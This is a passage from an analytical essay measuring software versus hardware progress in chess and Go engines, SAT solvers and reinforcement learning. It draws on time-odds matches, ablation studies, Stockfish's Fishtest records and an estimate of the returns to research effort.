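The programmer Christopher Whittington objected that much of this progress depended on hardware. Modern engines store what they learn during the search in large tables that old machines had no room for. A fast engine can also gather a lot of knowledge about a position in the first few milliseconds. In Czub, syzygy and Kaan (2025), syzygy replied that a PC could already have two gigabytes of memory in 2005, and that a single processor core became less than ten times faster over the next 15 years. The 2020 Stockfish would therefore have run well on a 2005 PC. But syzygy agreed that hardware had helped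 developers, because they could play huge numbers of fast test games and share the work over the internet.

The memory objection is stronger for older machines. Thorsten Czub challenged today's programmers to beat the Mephisto Nigel Short, a chess computer from the early 1990s with a 5 MHz processor and 8 KB of RAM. SSDF rated it at 1,950. Uri Blass guessed that modern knowledge could add at least 200 points on the same hardware, but that nobody would do the work unpaid. This supports Christiano's point that slowed modern engines may understate what continued research could have achieved on old computers.

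Agron Kovaci's *The 100:1 Time Odds Massacre* (2026) reports the largest recent series. Houdini 6.03, one of the last top engines without a neural network, had 15 minutes per game plus 10 seconds per move. Stockfish 18 had a hundredth of that time and a sixteenth of the memory for its transposition table, but won 65.5–34.5, which corresponds to a lead of about 110 Elo points.

Kovaci then gave Houdini the same time advantage against 20 modern engines. After 800 games it had scored 396.5 points by Kovaci's count, almost half. In Kovaci's earlier table, after 720 games, its results ranged from 35 per cent against Stockfish 17 to 60 per cent against Horsie. Another engine developer, Conor Anstey, objected that Houdini 6 is a disguised copy of Stockfish. If so, self-play inflation may have widened Stockfish's lead, but it is less of a problem in the 20-engine test because that includes many other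 engines.

These matches give very different rates of software progress:

| Older engine | Newer engine | Years apart | Extra computation needed by the older engine | Yearly software gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fritz, 1995 | Stockfish 8 | 21 | 50 times | 20% |
| Rebel 6 | Stockfish 13 | 25 | 800 times | 31% |
| Shredder 6 | Komodo 8 | 12 | 44 to 80 times | 37 to 44% |
| Stockfish 3 | Stockfish 13 | 8 | 32 times | 54% |
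| Fruit 2.1 | Stockfish, April 2020 | 15 | more than 1,000 times | over 58% |
| Houdini 6.03 | Stockfish 18 | about 9 | more than 100 times | over 65% |

The lowest rate comes from the only comparison at the playing strength of the 1990s. The other old engines ran on modern hardware, so their rates include adaptation to that hardware. Progress may also have sped up, and the engines with neural networks benefited from training. No pair of engines has played both of Christiano's matches with enough games to separate these explanations.

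### The same test with SAT solvers

Researchers have run the full four-way test on real old hardware for SAT solvers, the logic programs that provided an earlier example of order dependence. Fichte and colleagues called it a "time leap challenge" and set three old solvers on a 2019 computer against three new ones on a 1999 computer. These are the average numbers of problems solved, out of 200:

| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
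|---|---|---|
| Old solvers | 53 | 80 |
| New solvers | 94 | 191 |

Those two teams had averages of 80 and 94, but they tied at 124 when the study counted every problem that at least one member had solved. Software's share of the total gain is 80 per cent if the hardware changes first and 30 per cent if the software changes first.

The solver results also show adaptation to hardware. MapleSat, which won the main solver competition in 2019, was the best of the new solvers on the new computer but the worst of them on the old one. Glucose, which is three years older, solved 29 more problems than MapleSat on the old computer. Fichte and colleagues suspect that tuning for modern hardware is partly responsible. They didn't plan to repeat the challenge soon, because developers would probably start optimising new solvers for the old computer, which would be unfair to the old solvers. That optimisation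 would help answer Christiano's question, because it would show how much researchers could still improve software for a fixed machine.

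## Ablation studies and systems that learn

Matches between whole programs measure the total gain from better software, but a program ten years newer may contain hundreds of changes. To measure the effect of one of them, programmers run an ablation, in which they remove or replace only one component and test the altered program against the original on the same hardware with the same thinking time. The drop in rating measures how much the component contributed to that program under those conditions.

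If the program learns, the tester can either remove a component from the trained version, for example by turning off its search, or repeat the training without that component. Repeating the training takes far more computation, but it is the only way to measure what a component adds to learning.

### Why the parts need not add up

Robert Hyatt, posting as bob in *Hardware vs Software*, gave rough values for two search techniques he had measured in the engine Crafty. Null-move pruning drops a line if a side could pass its turn and still stand well. Late-move reductions search moves less deeply when they come late in the ordering. Either technique alone added about 80 Elo points, but both together added only 120, so removing one from an engine that had both lowered its rating by 40.

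Adding the losses from the two ablations would therefore give 80 points, 40 for each technique, while adding the gains from testing each one alone would give 160. The actual gain is 120. The techniques overlap because they cut short many of the same lines.

Components can also depend on each other. Hernandez and Brown report in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* that ShuffleNet, an image-recognition network, didn't learn at all when they tried to train it without batch normalisation, a step that rescales the signals between layers. An ablation would give batch normalisation all the credit for ShuffleNet's performance, and would give the same credit to any other component the network can't learn without.

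A component can help in one game and hurt in another. *Robust Deep Monte Carlo Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2025) tested a poker-learning system with different parts removed. The system did best without the component that adds exploratory moves in Kuhn poker, a tiny game with three cards, and without the store of past experience in the larger Leduc poker.

### Search techniques in chess

Stockfish's developers use ablation to measure how much each step of its search contributes. NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20200110-0231* (2020) reproduces estimates from January 2020, each based on 20,000 games with ten seconds a side plus a tenth of a second per move, with an error of about 3 points. Futility pruning, which ends a line early when one side is so far ahead that a few more plies are unlikely to matter, was worth about 50 points. A group of rules for dropping moves near the end of the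 search was worth about 200. Eighteen months earlier, the estimates had been about 30 and 170. Neither technique was new, so the increase probably came from better tuning or changes elsewhere in the program.

Another set of values comes from Dumb, a simple engine. Its programmer, abulmo2 (2025), in *Only alphabeta engine*, listed what it gains from methods that skip or shorten lines without proof that they are bad:

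| Technique in Dumb | Elo points |
|---|---|
| Late-move reductions | 259 |
| Null-move pruning | 92 |
| Razoring | 50 |
| Late-move pruning | 27 |
| Futility pruning | 18 |
| ProbCut | 8 |
| Sum | 454 |

The programmer puts the total gain at about 450 points, so in this case the gains from the individual techniques do add up to the total. This would be expected if the programmer added the techniques one after another, because the steps then sum to the total in any order. The gain credited to each technique could be quite different in another order.

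Late-move reductions add 259 points in Dumb but far less in some other engines. Hyatt, in *value of LMR and null-move*, removed them from Stockfish 1.8 and at first measured a loss of 38 points, then 64 after about 2,400 games for each version. Hyatt didn't know why the loss was so small. Ed Schröder replied with a match between the two versions in 15-minute games. The normal version scored 65 per cent, with 37 wins, 56 draws and 7 losses, which is a lead of about 108 points with a margin of error of around 45. Self-play inflation may explain part of the difference, since Hyatt's test included other engines. Search reductions may also matter more in longer games.

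These values also don't show how much of the progress since a given date came from each idea. An ablation measures how much a technique adds to today's program on today's computers, and the technique might have added much less when programmers first tried it.

### The switch to NNUE

In August 2020, Stockfish's developers added NNUE, the largest single change to the engine in recent years. They trained this small neural network on evaluations of millions of positions, obtained from searches of moderate depth. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE evaluation* explains that a typical move changes only part of the network's calculation, so the engine has to redo only that part. Programmers first used the method in shogi, or Japanese chess.

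The network made the engine slower. Copeland, in *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement*, reports that the new version examined about 50 million positions a second, half as many as before. The developers' tests gave both versions the same time, so the results already include this loss of speed:

| Test conditions | Games | Elo gain | Elo gain without draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds plus 0.1 per move, one thread | 60,000 | 93 | 181 |
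| 20 seconds plus 0.2 per move, eight threads | 40,000 | 89 | 271 |

By the usual measure, NNUE produced the same gain in both tests. But 61 per cent of the games in the second test ended in draws, compared with 45 per cent in the first. When only wins and losses are counted, NNUE helped considerably more in the second test, where the engine had up to 16 times as much computation.

In the Stockfish developers' speed tests, doubling the thinking time added about 73 points. At that rate, 89 points is 1.2 doublings, so adding the network helped about as much as using a computer 2.3 times as fast. The speed tests used somewhat longer games, so the conversion is rough.

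Doggers reports in *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger* that Stockfish 12, the first release with NNUE, was about 130 Elo points stronger than Stockfish 11. That figure also includes the effect of every other change between the two releases. The developers kept the old hand-built evaluation in the program until August 2023. By then it was about 250 points weaker than the network, according to Stockfish documentation quoted in *SF wiki exploration*.

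The gap grew from about 90 points to 250 partly because the networks improved. But the developers were also tuning the search to work with the network, and they had little reason to keep improving the old evaluation, which they planned to drop. A comparison that switched back to it in 2023 would have measured the effects of three years of neglect as well as the value of NNUE.

NNUE quickly spread to other engines. *The 20th Top Chess Engine Championship, TCEC20* reports that four of the top division's eight engines used it in the season that began in November 2020. Komodo, which had come close to relegation in earlier seasons, added NNUE, finished third and gained more rating points than any other engine in the division. Komodo's programmers may have made other improvements, but the network was useful outside Stockfish.

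### Network upgrades from 2020 to 2026

Stockfish's developers have redesigned the network many times since. The table gives the gains stated in the release notes for Stockfish 16, Stockfish 16.1, Stockfish 17.1, Stockfish 18 and Stockfish 19:

| Release | Change to the evaluation | Gain | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Sixth network design | up to 50 | 15 |
| 16.1 | Eighth design, second small network, hand-built evaluation removed | up to 27 | 16 |
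| 17.1 | None highlighted | up to 20 | 17 |
| 18 | Tenth design, with information about threatened pieces | up to 46 | 17 |
| 19 | Sixteenth design, with information about pairs of pawns; second network removed | up to 44 | 18 |

These gains also include improvements to the search and faster code, so they are upper limits on what the networks added. Version 19, released on 5 September 2026, no longer has the second network that version 16.1 introduced. The developers found that this network had weakened play in some positions.

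Hai (2025) and other participants in *Stockfish TI is coming* discuss separate tests of the threat information in version 18, which slows the engine down but makes each evaluation more accurate. The published wins, draws and losses imply a gain of about 2 Elo points in short games, 4 in longer ones and 7 in much longer ones. The standard errors are between 0.7 and 1.4 points, so the increase with game length is probably real. The participant syzygy explained that the more accurate evaluation needs enough time to make up for the lost speed.

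The gain also depended on the type of processor. In the longer games it was about 14 points on ARM processors, the kind in most phones. A developer quoted by Hai in the same discussion put it at about 15 on ARM but said it was neutral so far on x86, the kind in most PCs. The same pattern appeared again in August 2026, when a newly trained network was slightly slower than the old one but did better in very long games, according to NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20260819-1620* (2026). These are small cases of adaptation to hardware, since faster computers make the new networks more valuable.

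### AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program of 2017, learned entirely from games against itself. DeepMind tested its network design by training four versions on the same self-play games and giving each the same search and five seconds per move. The older design used one network to suggest moves and another to predict the winner. Combining them into a single network added around 600 Elo points. Replacing ordinary layers with residual ones, which let signals skip past some of the layers, added slightly more than 600.

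Together, two design changes added about 1,200 points with no increase in thinking time. Their value in a full training run may be higher or lower, because all four networks learned from games that the finished program had played. A program with a weaker network would have had to learn from its own weaker games.

DeepMind also tested the network without any search, so it played the move to which it gave the highest probability. Its rating was 3,055, compared with 5,185 for the full program. Search added 2,130 points during play, but the other 3,055 also depended on search. The network was trained to predict the moves that search selected, so much of what it played without search came from earlier searches.

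AlphaZero matched AlphaGo Zero about a year later with an eighth of the training compute, by Hernandez and Brown's estimate. They started from an earlier estimate that AlphaZero's whole training run used 4.4 times less computation. AlphaZero also reached AlphaGo Zero's level after 390,000 of its 700,000 training steps, so the saving was

4.4 × 700,000 / 390,000 = 7.9

Hernandez and Brown warn that this saving came mostly from one research group over a short time, so it shouldn't be treated as a long-run trend. They also found a fivefold saving in the video game Dota 2, where OpenAI retrained its program from scratch two months after the original version. Part of that saving came from training only on the final version of the game, whereas the original program had to adapt each time the publisher changed the game.

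These figures count only the final training run. The experiments that led to a better design, including the failed ones, also used computation.

### KataGo's saving in training compute

The most complete set of training ablations comes from the Go program KataGo. In *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, Wu (2019) compared KataGo with ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reproduction of AlphaZero. ELF trained on about 2,000 graphics cards for two weeks, or 74 card-years. KataGo became stronger than ELF after 19 days on about 27 cards of the same model, or 1.4 card-years, roughly 50 times less.

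Wu checked the result by playing three matches of 400 games each on a single card, and KataGo won all of them by 69 to 96 Elo points. To measure the parts, Wu then repeated about the first two days of training with one component missing each time:

| Component removed | Elo points lost | Factor by which training took longer |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing quick and full searches | 87 | 1.37 |
| Forced exploration, with its effects removed from the training data | 53 | 1.25 |
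| Global pooling, which gives each part of the network information about the whole board | 176 | 1.60 |
| Predicting the opponent's reply | 74 | 1.30 |
| Predicting the score and who will own each point | 190 | 1.65 |
| Go-specific inputs and small rule-based shortcuts | 161 | 1.55 |

KataGo doesn't use its predictions of replies, scores and ownership to choose moves. They help it learn because the result of a game gives only one bit of information, win or loss, for hundreds of moves. If KataGo loses because it misjudged one corner, the ownership prediction shows which corner.

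The six factors multiply to about 9.1, well short of 50. Wu suspects that 9.1 is too low, because several components were still becoming more valuable when the two-day tests ended. Other differences in how the two teams built and ran their systems probably account for some of the gap. KataGo also began with a small, fast network and moved to larger ones as it improved, and Wu did not measure the effect of this separately. Multiplying the factors also assumes that the components neither overlap nor depend on each other.

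The first four components could be used in other games, and their factors multiply to 3.6. The last two rely on knowledge of Go, and their factors multiply to 2.6. General methods therefore account for a little over half of the saving that Wu could trace, measured on a logarithmic scale.

### Self-play experiments in 2026

The most detailed recent study tests whether such savings carry over to chess. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, trained an AlphaZero-style program from scratch in two and a half days on one computer with eight graphics cards. Its strength against Stockfish 13 depended heavily on how much it searched:

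| Searches per move | Rating |
|---|---|
| None | 1,658 |
| 100 | 2,456 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 |

The first 100 searches added about 800 points, half of the total gain from search.

KataGo's mixture of quick and full searches, which had saved training time in Go, didn't help in Braun's chess version. Quick searches produce more finished games, but the network doesn't learn which moves to prefer from their positions, and in Braun's version they took up 43 per cent of the search effort. The extra results are valuable in Go because games are long, but chess games are shorter and the network was already learning to predict results well enough.

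Several other ideas improved one part of the system without making the player stronger:

- A method for giving hard positions more search brought the program's move preferences closer to those of a deep search. Yet the networks trained this way were 60 to 100 points weaker than comparable ones.
- A method for stopping searches early removed about 14 per cent of the search work, but training went only about 3 per cent faster, because most of that work had been running in parallel with other steps.
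- Sharing results between different move orders that reach the same position avoided less than 0.2 per cent of network evaluations and made the program 8 per cent slower.

That last result is surprising, given how much work a transposition table saves a conventional engine. Braun merged positions only if details such as castling rights and the history of repeated positions also matched, and few positions met that rule.

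Braun credits the final strength to the whole system and gives separate values only to parts tested in their own controlled comparisons. *Reproducing AlphaZero on Tablut* (2026) instead adds its techniques one at a time. Tablut is an old Nordic board game with unequal sides. The program improved when it trained on rotated copies of positions and kept a longer history of games. It improved again when it played a quarter of its training games against older versions of itself, finally reaching 1,235 Elo. Each step's gain depends on the earlier steps, so reversing the order might change the gains.

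### Sample efficiency in Atari games

Researchers have also measured progress in learning on a standard set of Atari video games, usually by counting the frames of play a program needs. DQN, DeepMind's early program for these games, learned each one from 200 million frames. In 2017, DeepMind's Rainbow combined DQN with six later improvements and matched DQN's best typical score after about 7 million frames.

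Some of the six improvements to DQN combined in Rainbow also overlap. Double Q-learning and duelling networks had each made DQN better on their own, but removing either from Rainbow made little difference to its median score. Removing the rule for replaying surprising experiences more often, or the one for learning from several steps at a time, lowered the score much more.

In 2021, a program called EfficientZero reached roughly DQN's level with about two hours of play per game, 500 times less experience than DQN used. EfficientZero runs a tree search to choose its moves and learns from each frame many times, so it uses more computation per frame, and its total computation did not fall by the same factor. Sample efficiency matters most when experience is hard to collect, as with a physical robot. In chess and Go, a program can generate its own games, so the main constraint is computer time.

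### Stored training compute

A test that equalises only the compute used during play counts a trained network as software, although its weights store the results of earlier computation. Most of the computation behind AlphaGo Zero's network was done in training. Without any search, the network was rated within 90 Elo points of the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui, which used 176 graphics cards to search.

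Stockfish's networks also depend on computation by another engine, Leela Chess Zero. The Leela project publishes its training data, and the notes for Stockfish 17 call this data essential for training Stockfish's networks. The networks for version 18 were trained on more than 100 billion positions evaluated by Leela. For version 19, the developers re-evaluated hundreds of billions of positions with a strong Leela network.

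If each of the 100 billion evaluations came from a search of 800 positions, the number AlphaZero used in training, AlphaZero's match machine would have needed roughly 32 years to produce them at its speed of 80,000 positions a second. Stockfish users can benefit from these evaluations on a laptop without a graphics card.

The match between Rebel 6 and Stockfish 13 can serve as an example of how the accounting changes the result. When hardware changes first, software gets 941 points of the total gain of 1,215, or 77 per cent. Stockfish 13 came out about six months after the switch to NNUE, so the network was probably worth somewhere between the 93 points of August 2020 and the 250 of August 2023. Moving those points from software to hardware gives:

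| How the network counts | Hardware | Software | Software's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| As software | 274 | 941 | 77% |
| As training compute, worth 93 points | 367 | 848 | 70% |
| As training compute, worth 250 points | 524 | 691 | 57% |

The last two rows instead overstate hardware's contribution, because they attribute the network entirely to computation even though people designed it and worked out how to train it. They also combine ratings from different kinds of matches. Still, most of the software gain since the 1990s remains even when NNUE counts entirely as hardware. That remaining gain also depended partly on development compute, which developers used to tune the older parts of Stockfish.

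In Go, the problem is much larger. KataGo's first full run took 513 days of computing on one graphics card, while its later networks used more than 15,000, according to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). If the first and later versions played a match on the same card with the same time per move, the entire improvement would count as software progress. But the later version had 29 times as much training, so it would probably have been stronger even with unchanged methods.

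How much of the training compute to count depends on the question. For users of a finished program, the training compute is spread over an enormous number of games, so it hardly matters. Developers with a fixed number of computers have to complete all the training before they can play a single game with the new network. The training is also specific to one game. *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that AlphaZero's method worked for chess, shogi and Go, but a network trained for shogi can't play Go well. Anyone applying the method to a new game can reuse the algorithm but has to repeat the training.

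### Old ideas on new hardware, or better training?

A commenter on *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* argued that neural engines succeeded because new hardware made old ideas practical. As evidence that their strength comes from the networks, the commenter said that KataGo reaches a strong amateur rank even on one processor core with a single playout per move, a level that older engines couldn't reach on large clusters. But the commenter thought that training such a network on the ordinary processors of 20 years ago would not have been feasible.

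In the forum discussion by Czub and colleagues, Thorsten Czub made a similar case for chess. He argued that neural networks would never have become important without graphics cards, and that Stockfish's network, though it runs on an ordinary processor, was a side effect of Leela's success on graphics cards. John Kominek added that Stockfish's developers use what is effectively a supercomputer, and could not have built today's engine with only the computing power of phones. He called the relationship between hardware and software a causal loop that nobody can fully untangle.

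NNUE's history doesn't quite fit Czub's account. The method came to Stockfish from shogi, and its first networks learned from searches of moderate depth, though Leela's data became essential for later ones.

The other view is that the training methods were the advance. The best evidence comes from comparisons that hold hardware and training data fixed, or count all the training. AlphaGo Zero's two design changes added 1,200 Elo points when the networks trained on the same games. KataGo needed a fiftieth as much training as ELF on the same model of graphics card, and Wu says several people have used its code to reach strong or top amateur level from scratch within days on a single card. Faster chips can't explain these results, and neither can the training compute stored in a network, because the savings are in the training itself.

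Christiano replied to the commenter that he doubted neural networks make the older record irrelevant. Research on network designs and training methods differs from research on tree search, but if extra research effort brings similar returns in several fields, those returns are some evidence of what it would bring in AI.

The two views partly concern different periods. The first large self-play programs needed far more hardware than earlier researchers could have obtained. Wu estimates that DeepMind's main AlphaZero run for Go took about 41 chip-years. Within two years of such a program's appearance, researchers had greatly reduced the computation needed for training. Hernandez and Brown think that even larger efficiency gains may come before a new ability first appears, when nobody can measure them. They suggest that simply scaling up DQN until it matched AlphaGo at Go could easily have taken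 1,000 times as much computation.

KataGo's later networks benefited from both better algorithms and more computation. By 2022 they had received 15,000 card-days of training, 29 times as much as the first version. That was still only a little more than half of the 27,000 card-days that went into ELF, which the first version of KataGo had already beaten.

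## Research effort behind the gains in Stockfish

Forecasting software gains requires knowing how much research past gains took. Few projects record this, but Stockfish's developers do as a by-product of how they work. Since 2013 they have decided which changes to keep by playing games on Fishtest, a network of volunteers' computers, and the tests are public.

A developer submits a patch, a small change to the code. Volunteers run a program in the background that downloads the current Stockfish and the patched version, plays them against each other and uploads the results, according to Stockfish's *Welcome to Fishtest*. A patch usually has to pass two stages of testing, the first with ten seconds a side plus a tenth of a second per move, and the second with six times as much time. New neural networks go through the same two stages, according to Stockfish's *Creating my first test*.

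Some Stockfish patches only have to pass a test that checks they don't weaken the engine. NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20251223-2042* (2025) records one such patch, which lets processor threads share information gathered during a search and passed its test after 83,200 games.

Developers also use Fishtest to tune numbers in Stockfish's code. The tuning method shifts a set of numbers at once in random directions, plays that version against one with the opposite shifts, and moves each number slightly towards the winner's value. Because anyone can contribute a computer, Fishtest runs a statistical check for machines whose results differ suspiciously from the rest.

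### How many games it takes to detect one Elo point

A patch worth one Elo point raises the expected score from 50 per cent to 50.14, or about 1.4 extra points in 1,000 games. Random variation can easily obscure a difference this small. If 45 per cent of games are draws, the standard deviation of a single result is 0.37 points. The error in the average score is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of games, so it takes about 255,000 independent games to measure a patch to within one Elo point with 95 per cent confidence.

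Fishtest reduces this number by having the engines play each opening twice, once with each colour, so an opening that favours White helps each engine once. It scores the two games as a pair, with five possible results from two losses to two wins. *Useful data* gives the full results of one match of 50,000 games. Scored in pairs, the games have a margin of error of 1.46 Elo points, but treated as independent they would have a margin of 2.26. Without pairing, it would therefore take about 2.4 times as many games to reach the same margin. Even with pairing, a margin of one point would take about 107,000 games.

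Even that isn't enough for a reliable decision. If a patch needed a measured lead of one point to pass, a patch truly worth one point would fail half the time. Suppose the developers want at most a 5 per cent chance of accepting a worthless patch, and at most a 5 per cent chance of rejecting one worth a point. The true gain then has to be 3.29 times the standard error. With pairing, the effective spread per game is about 0.24 points, so the number of games is

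N = (3.29 × 0.24 / 0.00144)² ≈ 300,000

According to Stockfish's *Fishtest faq*, four short games take about two minutes on one processor core. At that rate, 300,000 games would take 104 days on one core, or two and a half hours on a thousand cores.

### Stopping early

Most patches don't need that many games because Fishtest uses a sequential test, which can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. The developers choose two hypotheses, such as a gain of zero and a gain of one point. As results arrive, Fishtest calculates

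LLR = ln(probability of the results if the gain is one / probability if it is zero)

This log-likelihood ratio starts at zero. Fishtest accepts the patch if the ratio reaches +2.94 and rejects it if the ratio falls to −2.94. The number 2.94 is the natural logarithm of 0.95/0.05, which keeps each kind of error to about 5 per cent.

With the spread from the match above, a patch worth exactly zero or one point takes about 147,000 games on average, half as many as a fixed-length test. A patch worth half a point is the hardest to judge and takes about 240,000 games, while one that loses two points is rejected after about 33,000. The savings on bad patches matter most because most patches are bad. According to the release notes for Stockfish 15, the developers tested nearly 13,000 changes and kept the best 200.

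Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics* explains that the actual limits use normalised Elo, which divides the lead by the spread of the results, so the expected length of a test doesn't depend on how many games are drawn or which openings are used. Common limits are zero and two normalised points. In the 50,000-game match, two normalised points equalled about one ordinary point.

Recent tests have been about as long as these calculations suggest. NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20251228-1355* (2025) records a patch to the search reductions that passed its test in short games after 141,120 of them, with 36,860 wins and 36,390 losses, a lead of 1.2 Elo points. Another patch, in *Dev Builds » 20251221-1443* (2025), removed a rule for ageing entries in the transposition table. It passed two tests in much longer games, after 107,006 and 263,190 games, with leads of 1.1 and 0.9 points. These leads are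 probably a little too high, since a test ends when the results happen to look good.

From version 14 to version 15, Stockfish gained between 42 and 74 points in very fast games, depending on the openings. Developers kept 200 changes for version 15, so the average change added at most 0.4 points.

### The computer time donated

Chess for All Ages (2015) quotes totals of more than 250 years of processor time and 165 million games for Stockfish testing by April 2015. By November 2026, the totals were more than 20,900 years and 10.3 billion games. Between those dates, volunteers supplied the equivalent of about 1,800 processor cores running continuously. The release notes for Stockfish 17.1 describe a reliable supply of testing computers as key to the engine's progress.

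### The law of motion

Erdil and colleagues used Fishtest's records to estimate how quickly further gains become harder to find. They started from an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 to explain productivity growth in whole economies:

(1/A) × dA/dt = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

A is Stockfish's software efficiency, which doubles when the engine needs half the computation to reach the same strength. The left-hand side is the growth rate of A. I is the research input per day, and θ is a constant that sets the overall pace.

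The exponent β describes how much harder progress becomes as the engine improves. If β is zero, a given amount of research always produces the same percentage gain. If β is 1, doubling the engine's efficiency halves the growth rate that the same amount of research produces. The exponent λ describes how the growth rate depends on the amount of research done at the same time. It is below 1 if, for example, people working in parallel often try the same ideas.

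Now suppose that research input grows at a steady rate g_I. Efficiency can grow at a steady rate g_A only if the right-hand side of the equation stays constant, so the rise in I^λ has to cancel the fall in A^(−β). This requires

λ × g_I = β × g_A

so

g_A / g_I = λ / β = r

The ratio r measures the returns to research effort. If r is 0.5 and research input grows by 10 per cent a year, efficiency eventually grows at a steady 5 per cent a year.

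### The estimate for Stockfish

To measure A, Erdil and colleagues took the Elo gains that Stockfish's developers had published and converted each gain of ΔE points into an efficiency factor:

efficiency factor = e^(ΔE / 142.987)

By this formula, a doubling of efficiency corresponds to 142.987 × ln 2, or about 99 Elo points. The ratings come from special matches that the developers run periodically to track overall progress. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, those of August 2020 were matches of 40,000 games at the longer time limit. The study measured research input by the number of tests that Fishtest completed each day. The data run from 2013 to 2023, with 255 points for efficiency and a daily series for research input.

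| | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| β | 0.476 | 0.066 |
| λ | 0.392 | 0.079 |
| r = λ/β | 0.825 | 0.15 |

At these values, doubling the number of tests per day speeds efficiency growth by 31 per cent, and each doubling of efficiency slows it by 28 per cent. To keep growth steady while efficiency doubles, the developers would have to run 2.3 times as many tests per day.

If r is above 1, software that did its own research could in principle keep accelerating on a fixed stock of computers. The estimate is below 1, but its 95 per cent range runs from about 0.53 to 1.12. If the model is right and its errors follow a normal distribution, there is roughly a one in eight chance that the true value is above 1.

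The data suggest that testing affects progress. The study's test of the hypothesis that it has no effect (λ = 0) gave a p-value of 0.004. When Erdil and colleagues applied the same approach to productivity in the US economy, they couldn't rule out that research input had no effect.

The study also estimated r for four other kinds of software, with median values from 1.08 for linear programming to 3.54 for SAT solvers. Each of these estimates rests on a single average growth rate. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, a summary of the study, therefore gives more weight to the chess result.

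### Why dividing the growth rates gives 2.4

A simpler way to estimate r is to divide the growth of efficiency by the growth of input. Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55 per cent a year and the number of tests by 23 per cent, which gives

r = 0.55 / 0.23 ≈ 2.4

This is almost three times the fitted value. The division is correct only if efficiency has settled into steady growth, and Stockfish's hadn't. With r at 0.825 and input growing by 23 per cent a year, efficiency would steadily grow by only 19 per cent a year. But Stockfish gained about 120 Elo points in Fishtest's first twelve months, which is growth of 84 per cent a year by the conversion formula.

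A likely reason for the early burst is that Fishtest suddenly gave the developers far more games than they had before, and many improvements were still easy to find. Simple division attributes gains to the later growth in testing when they came from the high level of testing at the start. In the law of motion, the effect of the starting point fades over about 1/(λ × g_I), which is 11 years at the fitted values, and the data covered only ten years.

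If the fitted law is right, growth should have continued to slow unless testing increased faster. Stockfish 18 and 19 together gained up to 90 Elo points over the two years from September 2024. Under the conversion formula, that is 31 per cent a year, well below the earlier average of 55 per cent. However, slower Elo growth doesn't necessarily mean slower efficiency growth, because each doubling of computation may now add fewer points.

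### The jump in 2020

The data also include one very large step, the switch to the NNUE neural network in August 2020. It added about 90 Elo points, which the formula turns into a factor of 1.9 in efficiency, or more than a year's progress at the average rate. Computer Chess Index (2026) also shows this step in the three ratings it gives for each release. On all three, the largest gain between consecutive releases from 8 to 18 was from Stockfish 11 to Stockfish 12, the first with the network.

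Most statistical models assume that progress varies only modestly around its average, so a jump like this would distort their estimates. Erdil and colleagues used a model that allows rare large gains, but jumps of this size were still uncommon when they simulated the fitted model.

As a further check, they fitted the law to the first 80 per cent of the data and predicted the rest. The version in which testing matters did better than the one in which it doesn't, by a likelihood factor of about 16. They chose the cut-off so that the jump fell in the first part, because otherwise the comparison would have depended mainly on which version made a huge jump seem less unlikely.

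The input data also omit some of the research behind the jump. Fishtest's count includes tests of the finished networks but none of the outside work by shogi programmers and the Leela project that led to them. The law of motion therefore treats the arrival of NNUE as luck, although much of it resulted from that work.

### Which way the cause runs

Testing may speed up progress, but progress may also attract more testing, a problem economists call endogeneity. Volunteers might donate more computer time when Stockfish is winning championships, and developers might submit more patches when a new method gives them more ideas to try.

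When Fishtest began, one participant in the forum discussion *Beta for Stockfish distributed testing* hoped that a public list of contributors would encourage testers to compete, and that an open project would attract more talented developers. The estimate of λ, and therefore r, could be too high if success brought in more tests, or too low if people ran more tests when progress was slow.

The standard remedy is to find something that changes the amount of testing but doesn't otherwise affect progress, such as a company donating a thousand processors for reasons unrelated to chess. Erdil and colleagues looked for such a variable and found none with enough data, so they describe the evidence that testing drives progress as weak, despite the low p-value.

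### How r depends on the conversion from Elo

The conversion constant matters more than any of these statistical problems. Suppose the true constant is C′ instead of C. Every efficiency factor is then raised to the power C/C′. The law of motion still fits equally well, with the same λ, but β is multiplied by C′/C. So

r′ = r × C / C′

If each doubling of computation adds half as many Elo points, the same rating gains are equivalent to twice as many doublings, so r is twice as high. It reaches 1 when a doubling adds about 82 points (0.825 × 99).

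The constant comes from a small set of tests by Stockfish's developers, who measured gains of 4.7, 12.2 and 20.9 points from speed-ups of 4, 8 and 16 per cent in games of a minute a side. A least-squares line through these three results, with speed on a logarithmic scale, reproduces the constant's value of 142.987. Each gain has a margin of error of about 2.6 points, so the constant has a margin of about 15, and r ranges from roughly 0.75 to 0.92.

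*Useful data* also recommends the linear rule only for speed-ups below about 5 per cent, whereas Stockfish's efficiency doubled about eight times over the ten years. In the developers' test of an eightfold increase in time, each doubling added only 73 points.

One argument for the small-step figure is that Stockfish improved through small patches. A patch worth one point is comparable to a speed-up of less than 1 per cent, so it should be converted using the gain from small speed-ups. But the developers' progress matches often compare versions many patches apart, and NNUE alone was worth nearly a full doubling of speed.

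The following table applies several exchange rates to the whole record. The third and last rows are explained below.

| Elo points per doubling | Where the figure comes from | r |
|---|---|---|
| 146 | Small speed-ups in ten-second games | 0.56 |
| 99 | Small speed-ups in one-minute games, used in the study | 0.83 |
| 126 | Stockfish 3 against Stockfish 13 | 0.65 |
| 82 | Break-even value | 1.00 |
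| 73 | Eight times as much time, starting from one-minute games | 1.13 |
| 41 | Stockfish 14 against Stockfish 17 | 2.0 |

### Checking the growth rate against matches

Matches between old and new versions measure the saving in computation directly, so they can test the conversion. Stockfish 3 needed 32 times as much computation to play as well as Stockfish 13, which came out eight years later. That is a gain of 54 per cent a year, which seems almost identical to the study's 55 per cent.

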